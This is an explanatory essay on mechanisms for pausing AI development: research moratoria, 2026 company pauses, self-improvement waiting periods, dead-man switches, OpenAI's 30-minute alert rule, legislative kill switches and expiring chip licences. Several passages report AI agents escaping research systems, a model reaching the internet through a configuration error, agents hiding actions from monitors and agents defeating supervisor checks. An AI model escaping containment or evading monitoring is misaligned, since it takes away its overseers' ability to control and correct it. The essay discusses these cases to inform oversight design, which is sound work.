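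Each house of Congress is supposed to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but for more than 40 years neither house held a vote on one. Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority in both houses. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling made such votes unconstitutional, so Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions.

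Some of these renewals may be sensible, since many of the emergencies are the legal basis for economic sanctions that Congress supports. But the expiry date does little to restrain a president, because the person who wants the power can renew it alone by issuing a short notice. Similarly, if a training run needs fresh permission every Friday, and one executive can sign for it alone and does so each week without reading the test results, the run will continue much as it would have with no rule.

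### What ended earlier research moratoria

Scientists and governments have paused dangerous research before, and these pauses rarely kept to their original timetable.

| Moratorium | Planned length | Actual length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961 | One year, renewable | About 34 months | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Research on more transmissible H5N1 flu, 2012 | 60 days | About 12 months | The researchers declared that its aims had been met |
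| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017 | Until the government adopted a new policy | About 38 months | The government adopted the policy |

The United States and Britain offered to stop nuclear tests for a year from 31 October 1958, while they negotiated a permanent ban with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November and then stopped too. President Eisenhower later extended the American pause to the end of 1959. When it ran out, he announced that the United States was free to test again but would give notice first.

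The promise had expired, but none of the three governments resumed testing for another 20 months because none wanted to be the first. (France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.) The Soviet Union exploded a bomb on 1 September 1961, only a day or two after announcing its decision to resume, and the United States followed two weeks later. When rivals pause together, fear of blame can therefore keep the pause going after it formally expires, and one rival's decision can end it within days.

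The flu pause began in January 2012, after two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Thirty-nine researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days so that governments and international bodies could discuss it. The 60 days passed without an agreed policy, and the researchers continued the pause. In January 2013 they announced that work could resume in countries that had settled their safety rules. Laboratories in the United States, and US-funded laboratories elsewhere, were to wait until the US government settled its rules.

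In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause had no end date and would last until the government had taken expert advice and adopted a policy for deciding which studies to fund. The main advisory board reported in May 2016, but the pause continued for another 19 months while officials turned the advice into a policy. During the pause, the government let some of the affected projects continue under exemptions.

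These three cases show that meeting the condition for lifting a pause can take much longer than answering the scientific question, because someone has to write and approve the new rules. Three famous cases can't establish how long a moratorium usually lasts, though. The flu researchers could wait a year without losing customers to a rival. AI companies have much more to lose from waiting, and their pauses have been shorter.

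### AI pauses from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major developer announced a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed, announced a new AI company that July.

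In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. A pause on starting such a training run might therefore have changed little at OpenAI for a while. Outsiders struggle to judge the effect of any announced delay because they can't easily tell when the work would otherwise have begun.

The pauses of 2026 did take place, and in each case the company that paused also decided when to stop pausing.

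| Pause | What was supposed to happen first | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | At least six months | Never began |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, summer 2026 | Stronger security and wider monitoring | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned run, August 2026 | More evidence of alignment | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Confidence in additional safeguards | 11 days |
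| Anthropic's next pretraining run, November 2026 | At least six weeks and enough progress on safety | Still delayed in early December |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the summer measures. They followed the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that OpenAI's Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Besides the two-week pause, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested smaller ones for evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. A later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra* (2026), dates the restart to 28 August, ten days after OpenAI announced the hold.

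These pauses covered only part of OpenAI's work. OpenAI acknowledged in September that the summer pause "did not halt all research". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of processors working on Astra-class models fell by about 59% in the week after OpenAI restricted those models in August. The number working on other models rose by about 17%, which offset most of the decline. If Astra-class models had been using a quarter of the processors, for example, total use would have fallen by only about 2%. The restrictions may have made OpenAI safer, because they applied to the models it was most worried about, but they may hardly have slowed its research.

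The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future. It didn't set a date for resuming or name anyone outside the company to judge whether that condition had been met.

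OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company prepared by telling teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research systems. The agents escaped by finding previously unknown flaws in software the company used, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though a more difficult route could still exist.

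The pause seems to have done some good, since OpenAI found and closed real escape routes, but the public could not follow it as it happened. The pause lasted eleven days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun around 20 September, but OpenAI did not announce it until 25 September. The company disclosed the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on its announcements would have thought training was still paused.

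The day before that disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. The review didn't test whether the September pause should end, but it shows that an outside certifier could be useful, and that it could certify little without a second visit to check the fixes.

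OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has since described a more regular process, in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. An internal advisory group "may" examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A model therefore stops between stages by default, but everyone who can lift the pause still belongs to the organisation.

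Anthropic's delay to pretraining, from November to January, has an end date, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. When the pause ends therefore depends on Anthropic's own judgment, and the company has not published what progress it would consider satisfactory.

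Anthropic has at least described how it is using the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It now requires tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive models and is revising the data and tasks it trains on. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but the staff moves suggest that the delay is real.

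Amodei stresses that no incident caused the delay. A company that pauses before an accident can choose a convenient moment between runs, but it has a harder time judging when to end the pause. After an escape, a company can at least check whether it has closed the route the model used. Without an escape, executives at a newly listed company, who must answer to investors, have to decide when general improvements are good enough.

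### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model help with research on its successors. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the next generation of AI. In its full form, a model would build its successor without human involvement. Amodei thinks current models can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

The wait is a trial and applies only to models that advance the frontier. The exemption for safety and security work covers a model only after Anthropic has judged it safe to use internally. Human researchers can use the time to study the model before it influences the next one. Amodei compares the wait to a nuclear reactor's control rods.

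His proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), a government agency could extend the wait substantially, with only narrow exceptions for safety work.

The effect of a wait depends on how fast new models arrive. In the most extreme case, each model builds its successor instantly once the wait ends. In a less extreme hypothetical case, a company finishes a better model every 30 days.

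| Wait | Most generations in a year if building is instant | Best model available for research if one arrives every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | The previous model for 14 days, then the newest |
| 60 days | 6 | Two generations behind the newest |
| 90 days | 4 | Three generations behind the newest |

So a 14-day wait would slow research only slightly at today's pace, and would only loosely limit even a runaway pace. A wait of 60 to 90 days would affect research much more. But neither wait limits how much each generation improves, and a company could still use older models to speed up its work while it waits. People could also dispute what qualifies for a safety exception, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful for research.

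Anthropic's wait ends automatically after 14 days, and the company may then start using the model even if its researchers haven't finished studying it. The legal wait would also end automatically unless the agency extended it. As with deemed approval, a worrying model would get through if the agency was too busy to act.

### Limits that last until monitoring improves

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example of a suitable milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects AI to start speeding up fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, possibly outpacing improvements in monitoring.

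He suggests basing the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the passage, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower scores mean better predictions. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would score about 0.69.

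The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores on text from its internal code. The last column below converts them into the typical probability a model gives to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
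| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Small changes in the probabilities correspond to large changes in the abilities, so a committee choosing a limit would have to argue over hundredths of a point. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that the range in the last row is an extrapolation, and that Pachocki, who isn't proposing it as the limit, doesn't know which abilities would appear there.

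Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, so they could stop a run when it reached an agreed score. But Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is a poor measure of danger on its own. Companies test on different text, so their scores aren't comparable. A model can also become more capable by reasoning for longer, with no change in its perplexity, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. He therefore wants developers to combine perplexity with other measurements.

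The proposal is still far from a working rule. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki gave no initial limit or starting date. Altman backed the proposal, but no other developer had publicly agreed to it when it was published. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to show that it could control the risks at one level before moving to the next. According to UA.News, they did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

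Amodei's version relies on the law. UA.News reports that he would let an agency block the training or deployment of a model that had reached a certain capability without suitable safeguards. He would let the agency set the thresholds, and he prefers this approach to a cap on how much computing power companies use to make models more capable. His criteria are less detailed than OpenAI's, but his plan, unlike OpenAI's, gives someone the power to enforce a limit.

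PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, had already proposed a stricter conditional pause, a treaty to stop the training of general AI more powerful than GPT-4 unless developers could guarantee its safety. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and deployments. The group accepted that guaranteeing safety might be impossible, in which case the pause would never end. It also wanted every member of the United Nations to sign, which would let any government delay the treaty.

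### Too weak or too powerful

Some critics think the American companies' proposals would let AI development move too fast. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short and would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" of full self-improvement, according to Common Dreams. Based on the arithmetic, he is right about the 14-day wait, but less clearly right about the legal wait, because the agency could extend it.

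Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. This criticism also applies to conditional pauses, because if nobody can test whether a model is safe, a certifier can only approve it on weak evidence or refuse indefinitely.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports Amodei's calls for risk reports and independent audits but doubts that they would constrain developers. He worries that a company's report could satisfy the rules without revealing much, and says that developers have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised. Amodei has also promised to stop if he concludes that AI can't be built safely. This would be a conditional pause, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Anthropic would discover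 that the condition had been met.

Other critics are more afraid of whoever controls the pause. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the regulator is a single point of failure in Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarises his complaint that Amodei worries at length about controlling AI but not about controlling officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to keep rivals out. The site is openly hostile to the proposal, but the worry about officials is reasonable. In June, Anthropic had to keep Fable 5 off the market until the government relented.

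In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator. UA.News also reports a reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who said that such influence usually grows slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument over AI is public. He is partly right, but the public debate won't settle the exact thresholds, which an agency would write later with technical advice from the companies. Amodei would apply his rules only to developers at or near the frontier, so small companies would avoid most of the cost until they became serious competitors.

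Ackerman's growing majorities could limit a regulator's power to prolong a wait. If five commissioners ran the agency, three could extend the first wait by 60 days, but any further extension would need four votes and published reasons. One hostile official could then no longer hold a model back indefinitely. But two commissioners could release a model for research by refusing a further extension, even if the other three still thought it was dangerous.

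## Dead-man switches and automatic stops

A dead-man switch is a device or rule that acts unless someone keeps signalling that it should not, so nobody has to notice the problem or agree on a response. It works on a much shorter timescale than commissioners who vote every 60 days, who can't do much about an agent that breaks out of its test environment between votes.

Suppose the company in the invented case fits a dead-man switch to its training run. Every hour the system messages the supervisor on duty, who replies with a code to reset a timer. If she misses a check, an alarm sounds and she has a ten-minute grace period to reply. If she still doesn't, the system saves a checkpoint and stops the run.

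The grace period gives the operator a chance to correct a slip and gives the machine time to stop cleanly. When a training job on Amazon's cloud service reaches its time limit, it gets 120 seconds to save its results before the service ends it, according to AWS's *StoppingCondition*. The time limit isn't a dead-man switch, because it applies whether or not anyone is watching.

The hourly check wouldn't have helped with the tie on Friday. The supervisor was awake and at her desk, so she would have kept entering her code all weekend while the committee stayed split. A dead-man switch trips only when something interrupts its signal. For a tie to trip it, the signal would have to be a fresh committee vote.

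### False triggers and missed ones

A switch can fail by stopping the run when the supervisor is fine, or by letting it continue when she isn't. Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common.

Suppose she misses 1 check in 100 for harmless reasons, such as a flat phone battery. A switch that acts after one miss will stop the run about once per 100 checks. If misses are independent, she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing both checks in any given pair. A switch that acts only after two misses in a row will therefore stop the run about once per 10,100 checks, from the formula (1 + *p*)/*p*², where *p* is the chance of a miss. The last column below leaves out the grace period.

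| Misses needed | Average checks before a false stop | With hourly checks | Longest a run can continue after she collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | About 4 days | 1 hour |
| 2 | 10,100 | About 14 months | 2 hours |
| 3 | About 1 million | About 115 years | 3 hours |

If each false stop costs $50,000, stopping after two misses instead of one saves about $4.3 million a year, but it leaves the model unsupervised for an extra hour when the supervisor is really out of action. If that happens twice a year, the two-miss switch is cheaper unless the model does more than about $2.2 million of damage, on average, in each extra hour. It could easily do more if it has internet access.

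The 115-year figure shouldn't reassure anyone, because misses are rarely independent. A supervisor who sleeps through the ten o'clock check will probably miss the eleven o'clock one too. If half of all misses are followed by another, the two-miss switch stops the run about once every 200 checks, or roughly every eight days. A second supervisor helps only if she doesn't depend on the same phone network. A real emergency may also be why nobody answers, for example if intruders have locked the staff out of their accounts.

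### Train drivers and computer leases

The switch gets its name from vehicles with a single driver. On many trains, the driver has to hold down a handle or pedal, and letting go cuts the power and applies the brakes.

But a pedal detects a driver's weight, not whether the driver is paying attention. In January 2003 a driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, south of Sydney, and his body kept the pedal down. The train took a bend far too fast and derailed, killing him and six passengers. A guard on board had his own emergency brake but didn't use it.

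Modern trains add a vigilance device. A buzzer sounds every minute or so, and the driver has to press a button or release the pedal and press it again. An incapacitated driver can't do that, though a drowsy one may learn to do it out of habit. A person supervising an AI could defeat her own switch more thoroughly by writing a script to enter the code for her, and an agent that obtained the code could defeat it too. The check is harder to fake if she has to answer a question about what the model did in the past hour, but an attentive supervisor will also fail harder questions more often.

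In computing, a lease is a permission that expires after a set time unless its holder renews it. Gray and Cheriton described the idea in 1989 for computers that share files. Suppose only one computer at a time may change a file. A server gives one computer permission for 30 seconds, and the computer renews it every ten. If that computer crashes, the others wait at most 30 seconds. Without an expiry, they might wait forever, because they can't tell a crashed computer from a slow one.

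Leases can go wrong when the holder freezes. A computer might stall for 40 seconds, then resume and change the file without detecting that its lease has expired and another computer now has one. Something other than the holder therefore has to enforce the expiry. One solution is to number the leases and have the file store reject any change that arrives under an old number.

OpenAI's Control Room enforces its stops from outside in this way, by denying a stopped job any further output from a model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research program itself may keep running. The company says a stop takes up to 35 seconds, and Raj attributes the delay to a cache of recent permissions, which saves checking every request afresh. Each stored permission works much like a very short lease. The Insider adds that OpenAI continually looks for models running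 outside the system, which a lease could not stop.

### When the switch launches an attack

Nuclear commanders face the same two errors, with far worse consequences. Their weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. A lock that needs a code from the president makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but an enemy could then prevent an authorised one by killing everyone who has the code. A fail-deadly switch strengthens the "always" side of the dilemma.

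The Soviet Union built a dead-man switch called Perimeter, often nicknamed the Dead Hand. It uses rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they fly over the country, they broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles below. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, described it in print, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that it was still on duty.

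Its trigger conditions are less certain, because the accounts come mainly from Yarynich and a few other insiders. They report that leaders would first have to switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors would then have to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and contact with the high command would have to be lost. Even then, a few officers in a deep bunker would make the final decision to launch the rockets. Soviet designers reportedly considered a version without the officers and rejected it. No public evidence supports claims that Russia now runs a fully automatic system.

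Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who sees missiles on radar has minutes to fire back before they land, and the warning may be false. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he can wait. The argument has merit, but it depends on the switch almost never triggering falsely. Its conditions are no more independent than the supervisor's missed checks, because one nuclear explosion, even an accidental one, could also cut communications. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it could hardly deter an enemy who didn't know about it.

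Each new British prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in safes on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

No outsider has read Britain's letters of last resort, but the options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, placing the submarine under an ally's command and letting the commander decide. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one test of whether Britain still exists is whether BBC Radio 4 is on the air. Unlike Perimeter, the letters may contain an order to do nothing. When the signal is missing, the commander has to carry out a decision that the prime minister made in advance.

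### Halting a falling market

American stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which automatically stop trading when the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls too far below the previous day's close. Circuit breakers respond to a danger sign rather than a missing signal, but like dead-man switches, they operate without anyone having to decide. China introduced one based on the CSI 300 index on 4 January 2016.

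| Market | Change from previous close | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7% fall | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| United States | 13% fall | The same |
| United States | 20% fall | Trading stops for the day |
| China, January 2016 | 5% rise or fall | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| China, January 2016 | 7% rise or fall | Trading stops for the day |

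The American circuit breaker halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Each time the index had fallen 7%, and the fall never reached 13%. On three of the four days the index closed below its level at the halt, so the pause didn't end the selling. An industry group later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, but the exchanges belonged to that group and so were partly evaluating their own work.

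China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days and closed the market on the first. On 7 January the index fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour, and trading stopped. When trading resumed, the index's loss reached 7% in about two minutes. The regulator suspended the breaker from the next day.

Traders appear to have rushed to sell before the circuit breaker triggered. If the index is down 4.5%, someone who might want to sell this afternoon has a reason to sell now, because there may not be an afternoon session. If enough people do this, they push the index down to 5%. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the Chinese regulator blamed it. The two thresholds were also so close together that anyone who had just sat through the first halt could expect the second. But investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency and the approaching end of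 a ban on sales by large shareholders, so the breaker may have sped up a fall that would have happened anyway.

AI researchers could respond to a known threshold in much the same way. If a team knows that one more warning this month will shut its project down, it may hurry its riskiest experiment or argue that the next warning doesn't count. Keeping the threshold secret would prevent this, but then outsiders couldn't check that the company obeys it.

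Restarting can also be risky. In an outage report, OpenAI describes a circuit breaker that had paused part of the system that allocates computing capacity among its models. During the pause, other software kept queueing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and knocked out many model servers, disrupting service for about 30 minutes. Stock exchanges avoid a similar rush by collecting orders during a halt and matching them in an auction before normal trading resumes.

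### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI adopted a rule for alarms that its staff can't tell are real or false. Automated monitors watch what models do during training and testing, and send a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams if they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

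The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the monitored computing.

The rule improves on the Friday committee by making a pause the default when there is doubt after a top-priority alert. The people who want to continue the run have half an hour to show that nothing is wrong. If the evidence is inconclusive or the team splits two-two, the run pauses. Ordinarily, someone who wants to stop a run has to show that something is wrong, and the run continues if the team is split.

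The published rule still leaves a good deal to judgement. Somebody has to decide what counts as conclusive, and how much to pause if one suspicious agent is part of a large run. The rule doesn't specify who decides if the three teams disagree about whether they have cleared the alert, or who may restart the work. If the monitors grade a serious problem as minor, the 30 minutes never start. "Expected to pause" is also an instruction to people, so nothing in it stops the run automatically if nobody answers the page. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the procedures call for an immediate pause, which is firmer than OpenAI's own wording.

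A month later, in September, a model in training reached the internet. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after that, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Staff did not shut the run down by hand until about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports the company's explanation that an expected automatic stop never came, which left people unsure whether the run was meant to stop at all. NDTV doesn't give the alert's priority, so the 30-minute rule may not have applied. If it did, staff overran it by about two hours.

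The explanation suggests that people took the absence of an automatic stop as a sign that no stop was needed. A partly automatic system can be worse than a manual one in this respect, because people may rely on the automatic stop in cases where the system relies on them to intervene.

OpenAI has also replayed the records of the July break-in through its new monitors. Business Today reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. A team following the rule would have paused the agents more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was testing its own monitors on a known incident, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would detect a new kind of escape.

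OpenAI's *Control Room* makes a pause much quicker to carry out, but the 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automated system initiates the pause. In September, the delay came before that point. OpenAI could close this gap and make the rule a true dead-man switch by having Control Room withdraw a job's permission at the thirtieth minute unless a named person had cleared the alert.

The main disruption would be more false stops. Suppose the monitors raise 40 top-priority alerts a month and one is real. If staff can clear 90% of the false ones in time, the automatic stop will pause about four harmless jobs a month. If they can clear only half, it will pause about 20. CIOL reports that OpenAI hasn't published how often Control Room stops jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms, so outsiders can't tell which figure is nearer. Even 20 may be tolerable for training runs, which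 can restart from a checkpoint. The greater danger is that staff who have seen 39 false alarms will dismiss the real one without checking it carefully enough.

### Kill switches and expiring chip licences

If nobody uses a kill switch, the system stays on. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, has the same default. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would get no direct control of the company's computers. The company would have to keep the means of stopping its model and use them when ordered.

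If officials couldn't agree on an order, the model would keep running. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

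Some researchers would reverse the default by building an automatic stop into AI chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discusses chips that need a renewable operating licence. The licence would be a short digital message that identifies the chip and sets a limit, such as a date or an amount of computing. The keyholder would sign it with a secret key, and the chip would check the signature with a matching public key stored inside it. If the licence ran out and no new one arrived, the chip would slow down or stop. The chip wouldn't need an internet connection, because its owner could load the licence by hand.

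Unlike any internal OpenAI rule, a design like this would work even if the developer refused to cooperate. Richard Ho, then OpenAI's head of hardware, argued for a related idea, kill switches built into the hardware. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* quotes his complaint that safety software assumes somebody can still pull the plug.

Expiring licences would be slow, however. If each lasts 30 days and the keyholder stops renewing them today, some chips will keep running for nearly a month. Hour-long licences would stop chips faster, but every brief fault in the renewal system would then stop them too. So this method is better suited to enforcing a long government halt than to containing an escape within hours.

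The keyholder could be the manufacturer, a government agency or an international body. Several parties could also each hold part of a key, with a minimum number needed to sign. If any three of five can renew the licences, it takes three refusals to stop the chips. If all five must sign, any one of them can stop every chip by doing nothing. If one signature is enough, all five must refuse before the chips stop, so a single careless or bribed keyholder can keep them running.

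The most serious objection is the risk of abuse. A government that controlled the switches could threaten to shut down a foreign country's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories, since it is hard to detect from a chip what its calculations are for. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued in 2025 that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers and hostile states, and Chinese officials summoned the company that July over suspected back doors in its chips. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in opposing kill switches, but foreign buyers' fears are real whether or not a back door exists. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, raised a similar objection to the Kill Switch Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), saying it was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency.

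An honest mistake could do as much damage. In December 2018, up to 32 million people on the British network O2 lost mobile data for most of a day because nobody had renewed an expired certificate, a kind of digital licence, in software made by Ericsson. Chip licences that all expired on the same date would carry the same risk, so a sensible scheme would stagger the dates, warn owners well in advance and slow the chips before stopping them. Each of these measures would also give someone running a dangerous model more time.

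Someone might steal the signing key or bypass the check, and the scheme would not affect the millions of chips already in use without it. For some years, a government that relied on expiring licences could stop only the newest machines.

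## How boards and joint ventures break deadlocks

If several organisations had to sign a chip licence, they would need a rule for settling disagreements. Company lawyers have long written such rules, because two businesses that each own half of a company can block each other indefinitely.

### What a tied vote does

OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, as are many large American companies. A Delaware board needs a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting to act, unless the company's documents require more. A tied motion therefore fails, as it did at the school board, and earlier instructions stand. If the board approved a budget in January that pays for a training run in June, the chief executive can keep the run going without a new vote.

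An odd number of directors typically prevents ties, according to the law firm Morris James, though one absence can make an odd board even. Equal partners rarely choose an odd board, because the extra director would give one of them control. According to figures cited in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009), about 80% of joint ventures incorporated in the United States between 1985 and 2000 had two partners, and more than 70% of those split ownership equally. Over half of the ventures therefore had two equal owners who could block each other.

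Joint venture partners often write a deadlock clause, which sets out what to do if they can't agree. The clause is easiest to write at the start, before either partner knows which side of a dispute it will be on.

### From a casting vote to closing the company

These are the main devices, from mildest to most severe. The times are approximate, and partners can agree on shorter ones for the first four.

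| Device | How it works | Usual time | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casting vote | The chair gets an extra vote in a tie | Minutes | A rule that grants it and a chair who is present |
| Referral to senior executives | The partners' top executives negotiate | One to four weeks | Executives with the power to settle |
| Mediation | A neutral person helps the two sides reach a deal but can't impose one | Weeks or months | Two willing sides |
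| Binding expert decision | A specialist answers a defined question | Weeks or months | A clear question and access to the evidence |
| Buy-sell clause | One partner names a price, and the other must buy or sell at it | About a month to choose, longer to complete | Money and a good idea of the value |
| Court-appointed custodian | A judge gives an outsider the power to act | Months or years | A lawsuit and proof of serious harm |
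| Dissolution | The company closes and sells what it owns | Months or years | An agreement or a court order |

A casting vote would have ended the safety committee's tie at 5 p.m. on Friday, but the run would still have continued because the chair wanted it to go on as long as possible. The Speaker of Britain's House of Commons by convention breaks ties in favour of further debate or of leaving the law as it is. An AI company could similarly let its chair use a casting vote only to stop a run. Some joint ventures rotate the chair each year, but this gives a partner whose turn is about to start a reason to stall until then.

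Senior executives can sometimes settle a dispute their directors couldn't, because they can trade concessions across the whole business. A mediator may also help if the two sides distrust each other more than they disagree, but neither escalation nor mediation guarantees a decision.

A binding decision by an outside expert breaks a deadlock, provided that the partners have already agreed who appoints the expert. Otherwise they can deadlock over the appointment too. Expert decisions work best for narrow questions, such as what a factory is worth. An expert asked whether an AI model is dangerous may find the evidence as inconclusive as the deadlocked committee did, so the contract also has to specify which side wins if the expert can't tell.

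In Delaware, any stockholder may ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to appoint a custodian, according to Justia's *2021 Delaware Code* (2021). When directors are deadlocked, the stockholder must show that the division is causing or threatening "irreparable injury" to the business. In Kleinberg v. Aharon (2017), the court appointed a custodian for a company that was close to collapse and whose six directors were split. But *Chancery Refuses to Appoint Temporary Custodian for Deadlocked Company* (2014) describes a case in which the court refused to appoint one before trial, although both the two-person board and the stockholders were deadlocked.

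Even a successful application can be slow. In the dispute over TransPerfect, a translation company, the Court of Chancery found the owners "hopelessly deadlocked" in August 2015. In July 2016 it appointed a custodian to sell the company, as Seitz recounts in the Delaware Supreme Court's majority opinion. The Supreme Court upheld the sale in February 2017, and the sale closed in 2018.

Under the statute reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 226*, a custodian normally has authority to continue the business, not to liquidate it. If a custodian took over an AI company during a dispute about a training run, this wouldn't rule out stopping a dangerous run, but it would make a general shutdown harder to justify.

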